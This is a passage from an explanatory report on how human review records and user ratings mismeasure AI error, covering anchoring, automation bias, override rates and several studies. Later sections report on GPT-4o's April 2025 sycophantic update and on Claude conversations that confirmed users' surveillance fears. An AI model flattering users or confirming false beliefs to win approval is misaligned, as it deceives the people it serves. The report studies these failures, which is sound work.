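In the running example, as noted earlier, a drop in detection from 40% to 20% lowers the override rate from 2.95% to 1.95%. The rate would fall just as far if the reviewers stayed the same and the AI improved, with errors falling from 500 to about 244. The rounded figures are:

| | Reviewers catch fewer errors | AI makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 244 |
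| Detection rate | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 100 | 97 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 95 | 98 |
| Override rate | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 400 | 147 |

The override rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Having an expert recheck all 195 overrides wouldn't help, because about half of them would be real AI errors either way. A drop in false alarms could also produce almost the same override rate. If reviewers stopped rejecting correct outputs and nothing else changed, the rate would fall to 2%.

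The number of errors and the detection rate may also change together. With 350 errors and a detection rate of 28%, the override rate would again be about 1.95%. The prevalence effect makes this combination quite likely, since a real improvement makes errors rarer and therefore easier to miss. A company that assumed its reviewers still caught 40% of errors would calculate that there were 244, which is 106 too few.

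Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a declining rate of disagreement as a possible sign of "growing acquiescence rather than improving agent quality". That suspicion is reasonable, but a declining rate is equally consistent with the agent improving. They also propose tracking review time. Reviewers may have stopped checking if they spend less and less time on each output while approving just as many, or if they spend no longer on complicated outputs than on simple ones. But reviewers also get faster with practice, so review time can't settle the question either.

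Comparing overrides early and late in the same session would be more informative. The model doesn't improve between a reviewer's first and fiftieth prompt, so if overrides fall, the cause is probably the reviewer or a change in the kind of work. This comparison could reveal fatigue within a session, but not a slow decline in attention over months.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn about training a system on these approvals. A tired reviewer may accept a confident summary or an oversimplified plan because it is easy to skim, and training would then encourage the system to produce more of them. The override rate would keep falling as errors became harder to notice, so a company watching only that rate could not detect the problem. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed.

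If reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors, about 4.1% of the outputs they approved are wrong, compared with 1.5% if the AI has improved. Carefully checking 500 randomly chosen approvals could help distinguish the two explanations, since it should find about 20 errors in the first case and seven or eight in the second. Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among the real work, would test the reviewers' detection rate directly.

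## How seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's verdict

Reviewers miss some errors that they would have caught if they had judged the case before seeing the AI's answer. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to be pulled toward an answer they have already seen. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what the machine failed to flag. Both are a problem for measurement because they make the reviewer's verdict depend partly on the answer it is meant to test.

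Suppose an AI classifies scans as normal or abnormal and is right 70% of the time. A doctor who never sees its answers is right on 90% of the scans, regardless of whether the AI is right. The two agree on 66% of the scans (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and when they agree, the AI is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer first and simply adopts it on a random half of the scans. They now agree on 83% of the scans, but the AI is right on only 80% of those. Agreement has become more common and less informative, although the AI hasn't changed. If the doctor adopts the AI's answer on a share *s* of cases, then

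observed agreement = *s* + (1 − *s*) × agreement without seeing the answer

An evaluator who treated the doctor's verdicts as correct would estimate the AI's accuracy at 66% in the first case and 83% in the second. An evaluator who knows that the doctor is right 90% of the time can calculate the true accuracy of 70% from the 66% estimate. To calculate it from the 83% estimate, the evaluator must also know *s*, which an ordinary review record doesn't contain.

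### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much showing reviewers a model's answers can raise that model's score. The study recruited 410 people online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, people read 200 quotes from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes each quote expressed. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw themes suggested by a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

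The researchers scored each model with F1, the combined score mentioned earlier. Its two parts are precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is 1 if the model's labels match the reference labels exactly and 0 if they have none in common.

| Model | F1 against labels from unaided people | F1 against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
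|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Each model's labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from changes in what people chose. Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a theme to 20 quotes, unaided people assign it to 20, and the two lists have ten quotes in common. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. After seeing the model's list, people accept six of its ten extra quotes and drop four of their own ten that the model left out. Their list now has 22 quotes, 16 of them also on the model's list. Precision is 80%, recall is 73% and F1 is 0.76.

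Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 assigned, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on how the form displayed them. People followed the suggestions even in a version of the form that labeled them as coming from an AI.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. People who saw suggestions failed the test questions about as often as those who didn't, and they reported more confidence in their answers. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, but 38% when the form had already highlighted them. This agreement, which researchers often treat as a sign of reliable labels, came partly from seeing the same suggestions. The suggestions could also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the discussions. Majorities of unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in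 four quotes, which made it the rarest motive for vaccine decisions. With GPT-4's suggestions, majorities found it in 19, which tied it for the second most common.

People often disagreed on this subjective task, so the unaided labels aren't necessarily right. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, in which case 0.47 was too low. But the 0.79 doesn't prove this, because the score would also rise if people merely deferred to the model. Schroeder and colleagues also note that specialists might have resisted the suggestions more than online workers did. Labels shaped by one model could also inflate another model's score. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 0.62) better than they matched those of unaided people.

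### When an automated judge lists the faults

Anchoring can also raise a measured error rate if reviewers see a list of suspected faults. The company Anoki generates 15-second video ads from online product pages and uses automated judges to check them for problems. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add anything the judges missed. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of the same 60 ads done with the findings on screen and with them hidden.

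When reviewers could see the AI's findings, a majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, for example because a suitcase wheel was in the wrong place. Two reviewers who saw the ads with the findings hidden marked 26% on average. One of them had reviewed the same ads with the findings visible two weeks earlier. That reviewer's rate fell from 57% to 19%, so the gap can't be due only to differences between people. Showing the findings makes the ad generator look much worse. The company rejects an ad if the product is wrong in even one scene, so it would have rejected 117 of the full set of 120 ads based on the marks made with the findings visible.

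Reviewers saw the AI judge's findings about products and accepted 75% of them. In a separate set of 120 scenes, where people labelled defects without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of the 56 scenes the judge flagged were defective, a precision of 0.46. Reviewers may have accepted many false findings, or the ads in the main review may have had more defects, which would make more of the judge's findings correct. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the main review and only 47% of the blind-labelled ones, which fits the second explanation.

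The reported figures are compatible with very different amounts of over-trust in the judge. On the blind-labelled scenes, the judge flagged 90% of the defective scenes and 33% of the clean ones. If those rates also held in the main review, about 65% of its scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right, so accepting 75% of the findings would not suggest over-trust. If instead only 24% of the scenes were defective, as in the blind-labelled set, at most about a third of the flags were right and reviewers accepted many false ones. Settling the question would require blind labels for the ads in the main review, which do not exist.

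The other evidence is mixed too. Reviews were shorter when the findings were hidden, but even when these reviews lasted at least as long as a typical review with findings, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority on the same ads. The reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked fewer scenes as the session without findings went on, so fatigue may explain part of the gap. Of the 29 product problems that reviewers marked but the judge hadn't flagged, 26 were marked by only one reviewer. Among the marked problems that the judge had flagged, only 12% were marked by just one reviewer. The findings may have helped reviewers notice details such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers, or reviewers may have agreed because they were all following the same findings.

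The software also copies the judge's finding into the reviewer's own answer when the reviewer clicks thumbs up. Reviewers kept the judge's description of the fault in 91% of these cases. Anyone who later used the stored answers to test the judge would partly be comparing the judge with itself.

### Fewer corrections where the AI is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide anchoring, because following an AI improves verdicts when the AI is right and worsens them when it is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reference answers, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

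Some people worked unaided, while others received "Top-N" assistance, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, and people couldn't see which was the model's top answer. In another form of assistance, Google's Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers for which it had high confidence.

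Top-N assistance barely changed the groups' overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's assistance, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These figures for Sonnet imply the following split:

| | Unaided people | People with Top-N assistance |
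|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| People right, Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| People wrong, Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

The second row contains the verdicts that would have exposed an error by Sonnet, which fell from about 500 questions without assistance to about 280 with it. The share of questions on which people and the model were both right or both wrong rose from 72% to 82%.

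Shi and colleagues measure this dependence by subtracting the share of questions that both would get wrong if their errors were unrelated:

excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(people wrong) × P(AI wrong)

Without assistance, people and the model are both wrong on 22.0% of questions, about 9 percentage points more than if their errors were independent (0.220 − 0.375 × 0.347). Even unaided people tend to fail on the questions that are hard for the model, so blind review doesn't guarantee unrelated errors. With Top-N assistance, the excess rises to about 14 points.

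A plausible explanation can lead raters astray. In one example, raters had to choose which of two nearly identical chatbot replies the original user had preferred. The user had preferred the one that ended with a question about a film the user had seen, and all three unaided raters chose it too. Three raters saw Sonnet's explanation that the question seemed "out of place without prior context", and all three chose the other reply. Neither group could see the earlier conversation, so the raters who saw the explanation had no way to test it. One of them reported complete confidence.

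These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. They also tested the models separately, so the model answer they scored wasn't always the advice people saw. Their software initially discarded answers typed in an unexpected format, which excluded about a quarter of the unaided answers on one dataset but almost none of the Gemini-assisted ones. Correcting this removed most of the apparent benefit of assistance on that dataset. The drop on questions the models got wrong is large and appears with both kinds of assistance, but a randomised experiment would be stronger evidence.

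### Judging first and then seeing the AI's answer

An obvious way to reduce anchoring is to make reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this method with 48 participants. The paper describes them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before classifying each sound. The others classified each sound on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

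The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then deliberately lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten sounds to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen didn't match the recording. The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

Judging before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't improve participants' accuracy. In the last block, 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The accuracy of their initial verdicts showed no significant decline across the four blocks, but they then changed correct answers to match a broken AI. Their confidence in their initial verdicts also fell. When asked after the experiment whether they had noticed any change in the system, only 37.5% of all participants reported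 that it had become less reliable.

In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every wrong verdict agreed with the AI. Someone who used the final verdicts as reference labels would conclude that the AI had been right about 42% of the time, when its true accuracy was zero.

The value of the data therefore depends greatly on which verdict the software stores. If the second verdict overwrites the first, asking reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's answer may gain nothing. If the software keeps both, the first verdicts can show that the AI is failing even when the final ones don't. The trial has limits, since the AI's decline was abrupt, the blocks always came in the same order, and participants heard recordings without examining a patient. The mismatched pictures also make it hard to know exactly what caused the results in the last block.

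But changing a verdict to match the AI is often the right decision. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes clinicians who diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and switched to its answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were right. The AI matched only 62% of the clinicians' first diagnoses, so using those as reference labels would have badly underestimated its accuracy, even though the clinicians made them without seeing the AI's answer.

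In another study, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians classified patients' throat conditions, then reconsidered after seeing an AI assessment of each patient's voice. Their accuracy also improved, from 49.8% to 56.8%. The share of precancerous or malignant lesions they identified rose from 54% to 75%, while their specificity fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%. These clinicians were right to let the AI influence them, but their revised verdicts couldn't serve as an independent test of it.

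### The same mistake from an AI and from a colleague

Reviewers' verdicts may also depend on who supposedly made the mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong. One version of the exercise had four of five answers correct and deserved 8, while the other had one correct and deserved 2. They told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

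When teachers saw a mark that was too low, their own marks were off by an average of 1.38 points if it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if the same mark came from an AI. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI's mark. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

When the mark was too high, teachers' errors were larger overall but didn't differ significantly between the AI label and the colleague label. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 points closer to the right mark under the AI label to 0.41 points further away, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for marks that were too low. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was too low.

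Comparing AI and human graders by how much teachers correct them could therefore be misleading. If both gave the same unfairly low marks, teachers would correct the AI less, making it seem more accurate. In other settings, reviewers may be biased against AI. As noted earlier, programmers adopt fewer suggestions from AI agents than from people, which may partly reflect distrust of AI.

### Facts that reviewers can check

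Anchoring should matter least when reviewers can work out the answer without the AI. Agarwaal and colleagues' reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words, which they could check by listening. They were probably right to reject most of them, because 62 of the same judge's 90 pronunciation flags were wrong in an earlier blind test. The large gap between reviews with and without findings appeared only for the product, where reviewers had to compare shapes and colours carefully with the catalogue photos.

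In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts who marked and labelled passages of text with the help of software suggestions also corrected most visible mistakes. When the software selected the right passage but gave it the wrong label, the typical expert accepted the label unchanged only 17% of the time. But experts using suggestions marked only 58% of the passages the software missed, compared with 74% for experts working without suggestions. A record of their corrections would therefore capture most of the wrong labels but understate how much the software had missed.

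Reviewers don't always check a suggested answer, even when they can. Goulas and colleagues gave teachers a list showing which of the student's answers were correct, so finding the right mark took simple arithmetic. Teachers still gave marks well away from the right one, regardless of who they were told had suggested the wrong mark. The AI label had a clear effect on humanities teachers but not on science and mathematics teachers, though the difference between the two groups was uncertain. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no errors on most images, but biased AI advice misled them on the one kind of image where the advice was wrong.

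Reviewers' opinions of the AI may not reveal this influence. In a similar experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who made more errors by accepting biased advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). If the same pattern held in everyday use, the highest ratings would come disproportionately from the people the AI had misled most.

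The results on Shi and colleagues' factual questions are an even clearer warning. People could have looked up the answers online, but their accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when they saw three suggestions that Sonnet had produced without searching the web. Nobody recorded who searched, so the reason is uncertain, but seeing a list of plausible answers may have made people less inclined to look for the right one.

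Access to the recording probably explains much of the transcriptionists' success in the dictation study described earlier. A doctor checking an AI-drafted note from memory has much less to compare it with. Shi and colleagues suggest giving reviewers search results and other evidence without the model's conclusion. They cite earlier fact-checking research in which people given evidence this way were better at judging when to rely on the AI.

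## When a correction or a rating shows an AI error

Even a careful reviewer who isn't swayed by the AI's answer may change an output that wasn't wrong. An override rate counts every change as an error, but reviewers change outputs for at least five reasons, and only some of them indicate that the AI made an error.

### Five reasons for changing an output

The first four examples below come from the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed about their edits. The last comes from an X-ray study discussed later in this section.

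| Reason | Example | Was the AI wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The output was wrong | The doctor said "possibly" and the draft stated the diagnosis as definite | Yes |
| The output was incomplete | The patient denied a symptom and the draft didn't mention it | Yes, if the AI had access to the information |
| The reviewer preferred another style | The doctor wanted short bullet points instead of paragraphs | No |
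| A rule or billing practice required it | An insurer wanted to know how many weeks of physical therapy came before an operation | Only if the AI was supposed to follow the rule |
| The reviewer was mistaken | A radiologist marked a fracture where the AI had correctly found none | No |

The edited text often doesn't show which reason applies. A doctor may add "possibly" because the software dropped the word, or add it as legal protection to a draft that reported the conversation accurately. One edit can also have two reasons. A clinician complained that after a question about black stool, the draft would read "black stool" when it should read "patient denies melena". Changing "black stool" to "melena" only substitutes the medical term, but adding "denies" could reverse the meaning.

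Omissions are hard to classify because most scribes can't read the patient's chart and miss anything not said aloud. When a patient points to a rash, some clinicians now say "on your right arm" so that the software can record it. Others describe the examination as they do it or recap the plan at the end of the visit. As more doctors learn these habits, they will need to make fewer edits, and the software will seem to have improved even if the vendor hasn't changed it.

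Guo and colleagues conclude that many edits reflect personal preference, and suggest that the software should learn each clinician's style. That makes sense for personalising notes, where a developer can learn from every change a doctor makes, but an evaluator who wants an error rate has to discard most changes of style. The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that programmers changed their code after about half of its code reviewer's comments, since some may have accepted a harmless suggestion about style.

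### Asking physicians what was wrong

A more direct method is to ask reviewers whether the output contained an error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot study mentioned earlier, used a short form that asked physicians whether a draft had misused something said in the visit, left something out, invented something or shown bias, and how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill it in.

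The physicians rated only 356 of the 7,545 notes, or 4.7%. The organisers had asked each of the 31 physicians for 20 ratings, 620 in total, but most sent fewer despite repeated reminders. All 31 had volunteered to try the software, so they may have been more favourable to it than their colleagues. Nobody knows whether the unrated notes were better or worse than the rated ones.

Physicians reported a problem in 32% of the notes they rated, but they edited 85% of the notes for which editing data existed. The two figures come from different samples. If the samples were similar, and physicians edited every note that had a problem, about 62% of the edited notes (53 of every 85) had no problem.

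The clearest example is the ear, nose and throat doctors, who edited far more heavily than the family doctors but gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they rated. Some of the family doctors' notes scored less than half of the maximum. The samples are small, but heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor found mistakes.

The ratings aren't a pure count of errors either. The form defined an omission as anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI, so a doctor who likes long notes will report more omissions in the same draft than one who likes short notes. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of the rated notes, so the 32% figure depends heavily on this definition.

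Physicians reported an error that they thought could cause serious harm in 5.3% of notes (19 notes). This number is more useful because a wrong medication dose or a false statement that the patient has diabetes is hardly a matter of style. But it includes only errors that physicians noticed and remembered, typically about four hours after the visit. Checking the notes against recordings would probably have found more.

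### When a radiologist and the AI disagree

Images are simpler to judge than notes because style hardly matters. A bone is either broken or not, so when the AI and the radiologist disagree, one of them is wrong. Two studies with reference labels show how much the share of disagreements in which the AI was wrong can vary.

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial product on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that causes fragile bones. Seven radiologists read the images without the AI, then read them again eight weeks later with its answers on screen. In the first round, at least five of the seven gave a different answer from the AI in 86 instances. The radiologists were right in 76 of these (88%). The AI had missed a fracture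 in 52 of the 76 and marked a false one in the other 24.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women. The AI was wrong in 145 of the 319 cases (45%) where it disagreed with a consultant, and in 278 of the 838 (33%) where it disagreed with a junior resident. Treating each disagreement as an AI error would therefore have been wrong more often than right in this study, though it would have been a fair approximation in the fracture study.

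Much of this difference comes from how accurate the reviewers were compared with the AI. Suppose that an AI is right on a share *a* of cases, a reviewer is right on a share *h*, there are only two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

P(AI wrong, given that they disagree) = *h*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

If the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, the reviewer has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree, whether both are right 60% of the time or 99% of the time. An override by a highly accurate reviewer is therefore weak evidence of an AI error if the AI is just as accurate.

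In Singapore, the published figures imply that the AI was about 85% accurate, while consultants reading with its help were 84% accurate and junior residents 79%. The formula predicts that the AI would be wrong in 48% of its disagreements with consultants and 39% of those with juniors. The actual figures, 45% and 33%, are further from 50% because people and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult images. These shared failures reduce the cases where only the AI is wrong and the cases where only the person is wrong by the same number, so the smaller group shrinks by a larger proportion.

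The fracture AI was 65% accurate per fracture, compared with 76% for the average radiologist. By the formula, a single radiologist who disagrees with the AI has a 63% chance of being right. If at least five of seven such radiologists disagree with it, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they are right rises to about 98%. They were actually right 88% of the time, so agreement among radiologists is strong evidence, though weaker than calculated. In seven of their ten mistakes, most of the group had seen a fracture that wasn't there, perhaps because these children's bones look unusual even when they have healed.

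A single person's change of mind was much less reliable. When radiologists in the second round of the fracture study changed an answer to contradict the AI, 70% of the changes were correct if counted by examination, but only 41% if counted by individual fracture. An examination counted as positive if the radiologist marked any image in it, so a radiologist could mark the wrong place and still get the examination right. Radiologists' corrections would therefore look more accurate in the records of a hospital that stored only "fracture" or "no fracture" than in those of one that stored the location.

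The two sets of disagreements also differ in whether the readers had seen the AI's output. The radiologists in the 86 fracture instances hadn't yet seen the AI's answers. The Singapore counts match the published accuracy figures only for the round in which readers could see the AI's scores, so they cover disagreements that remained after the AI could have influenced the reader. These disagreements are closer to the overrides in an ordinary review record.

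### What counted as the right answer

Two paediatric radiologists agreed on each label in the fracture study. Unlike the seven readers, they knew why the child had come in and could look at earlier scans. They could still have shared some of the readers' mistakes, as could the expert panels described earlier, so the 88% may be somewhat too high.

Goh and colleagues used labels that didn't depend on opinions about the mammogram. A biopsy had confirmed each cancer, and the other women had either a biopsy that found no cancer or no breast cancer diagnosis for 24 months afterwards. This is a stronger standard, but the selection of cases limits what the study can show. The researchers excluded cancers if the laboratory result came more than three months after the mammogram, and 248 of the 250 remaining cancers had a mammogram rating of "suspicious" or worse. The set therefore includes very few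 cancers that looked harmless at first, so the study can barely test whether the AI finds cancers that radiologists miss.

The researchers also chose equal numbers of women with and without cancer, which strongly affects what an override means. The table separates the consultants' disagreements by direction. The last column shows the calculated results if only five women in 1,000 had cancer and everyone made each kind of mistake at the same rate as in the study.

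| What the consultant did | Number in the study | AI wrong in the study | AI wrong if 5 in 1,000 had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed the AI's warning | 236 | 33% | 99% |
| Reported cancer where the AI saw none | 83 | 80% | 2% |
| Either | 319 | 45% | 82% |

The results reverse because nearly everyone is healthy, as in the earlier screening example, so whoever suspects cancer is usually wrong. The prevalence effect would change the exact percentages in practice, but the calculation shows that a hospital can't use this study's 45% to estimate the number of AI errors from its own overrides. It would need to know how common the disease is among its patients, and to count dismissed warnings separately from added findings.

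Percentages also don't show how much each error matters. In 100,000 such women, a consultant would correctly dismiss about 7,900 of the AI's warnings and find about 33 cancers that it had missed. If a dashboard counted all corrections equally, false warnings would make up almost all of the total.

### When experts can reasonably disagree

Whether a patient has a fracture or a tumour has a right answer even if nobody knows it, but some judgments about free text have no right answer. A doctor may shorten a paragraph about a patient's transport problems because it distracts from the diagnosis, while a colleague may want every detail because the patient keeps missing appointments. If each reviewed the other's preferred note, both might record an error.

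Researchers usually measure this kind of disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often two people would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 when two reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of notes and agree with each other on 85% of them. If they had each approved 90% at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, because the two reviewers mostly reject different notes.

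Even classifying edits takes some judgment. In the content analysis by Guo and colleagues, the coders reached an average kappa of 0.57, usually considered moderate agreement, even after rounds of practice and discussion. They were only labelling what each edit was about, such as a symptom or a test. Deciding from the text whether the AI had made a mistake would probably have been harder.

A low kappa can mean that one reviewer is careless, that the instructions are vague, or that the reviewers have different but defensible standards. Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong. When the radiologists in the fracture study could see the AI's answers, their average kappa by examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. Their accuracy also rose, from 83% to 91%, so some of the extra agreement came from better readings. The rest may have come from seeing the same AI output, as with the annotators who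 saw a language model's suggested themes.

Whether to resolve a disagreement depends on whether more evidence could settle it. If two clinicians disagree about the dose a patient reported, someone should listen to the recording and correct the label. If they disagree because the scoring guide doesn't explain what "complete" means, the guide's makers should rewrite it and ask again. If they still disagree after seeing the same evidence and applying the same definition, the evaluator should keep both verdicts.

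Suppose ten clinicians judge 100 notes written by an AI system, and six of the ten accept each note. A majority vote would give the system a score of 100%, even though four clinicians rejected each note. Now suppose all ten clinicians accept 60 of a second system's 100 notes and reject the other 40. The average acceptance rate is 60% in both cases, but the second system has 40 notes that need fixing, while the first probably needs a setting for personal style. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by keeping each clinician's verdict on each note.

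Ordinary review records usually contain only one person's verdict on each output. If a doctor rejects an AI-written note, the record doesn't show whether other doctors would have rejected it too. Having several people review even a small sample of the same outputs would show how much the override rate depends on who does the reviewing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users also act as reviewers when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, but few do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate of 1–3%. Their ratings may reflect how correct an answer was, how quickly it came or how pleasant it felt. OpenAI learned how much the difference matters when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

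OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company improves its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

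The new version then went through the usual checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which are curated tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that people in the test were more likely to return to this version every day.

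The warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who try each new version by talking to it, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some said that this one felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, but none of its release tests measured it. Managers gave the good numbers more weight than the experts' vague objection.

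OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions in response to early use and user feedback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

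OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up ratings had probably added to the effect. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the ratings.

The evidence that ratings failed as a measurement is stronger. Training had already rewarded the model for answers that users would like, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked its answers. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether pleasing users had made the answers better. Test developers face the same problem when they tune a system on the questions they later use to score it.

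OpenAI's offline evaluations also missed the problem because they had no questions about sycophancy, while wider use exposed it within days. The case therefore doesn't show that curated tests are better than real use. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let expert testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

Many users' approval was sincere, and for some it lasted. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested that the newer model was colder. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps about 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Their ratings would have been accurate evidence of what they enjoyed, but not of whether the model told them the truth.

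### High ratings for harmful conversations

Anthropic found a similar pattern in ratings of its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, meaning that they could lead users to believe false things, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one severe pattern, users described being followed or spied on, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain".

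In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 0.08% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. To study ratings, the researchers used a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A version of Claude graded each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers then calculated the share that had received a thumbs up.

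Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, borrowed moral judgments or delegated actions each had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it didn't arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more kindly than requests for code.

When there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief still scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below it. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then come back to complain that "it wasn't me". The most likely explanation is that people give low ratings to conversations they regret, and someone who has accepted a false belief doesn't yet know there is anything to regret. A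 thumbs up can therefore be most misleading when the AI has convinced the user of something false.

Sharma and colleagues note several limits to this finding. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might have liked one helpful answer and ignored the rest. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply. The automated grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is accurate enough to show a broad pattern, but mild cases could easily be confused with moderate ones. People who click the rating buttons also aren't typical of all users.

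A further experiment suggests that the harm doesn't pass automatically from users' preferences into the model. Companies often train AI models using scores from a preference model, which predicts which answers are better. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so the preference model neither favoured such answers, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

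### Written complaints

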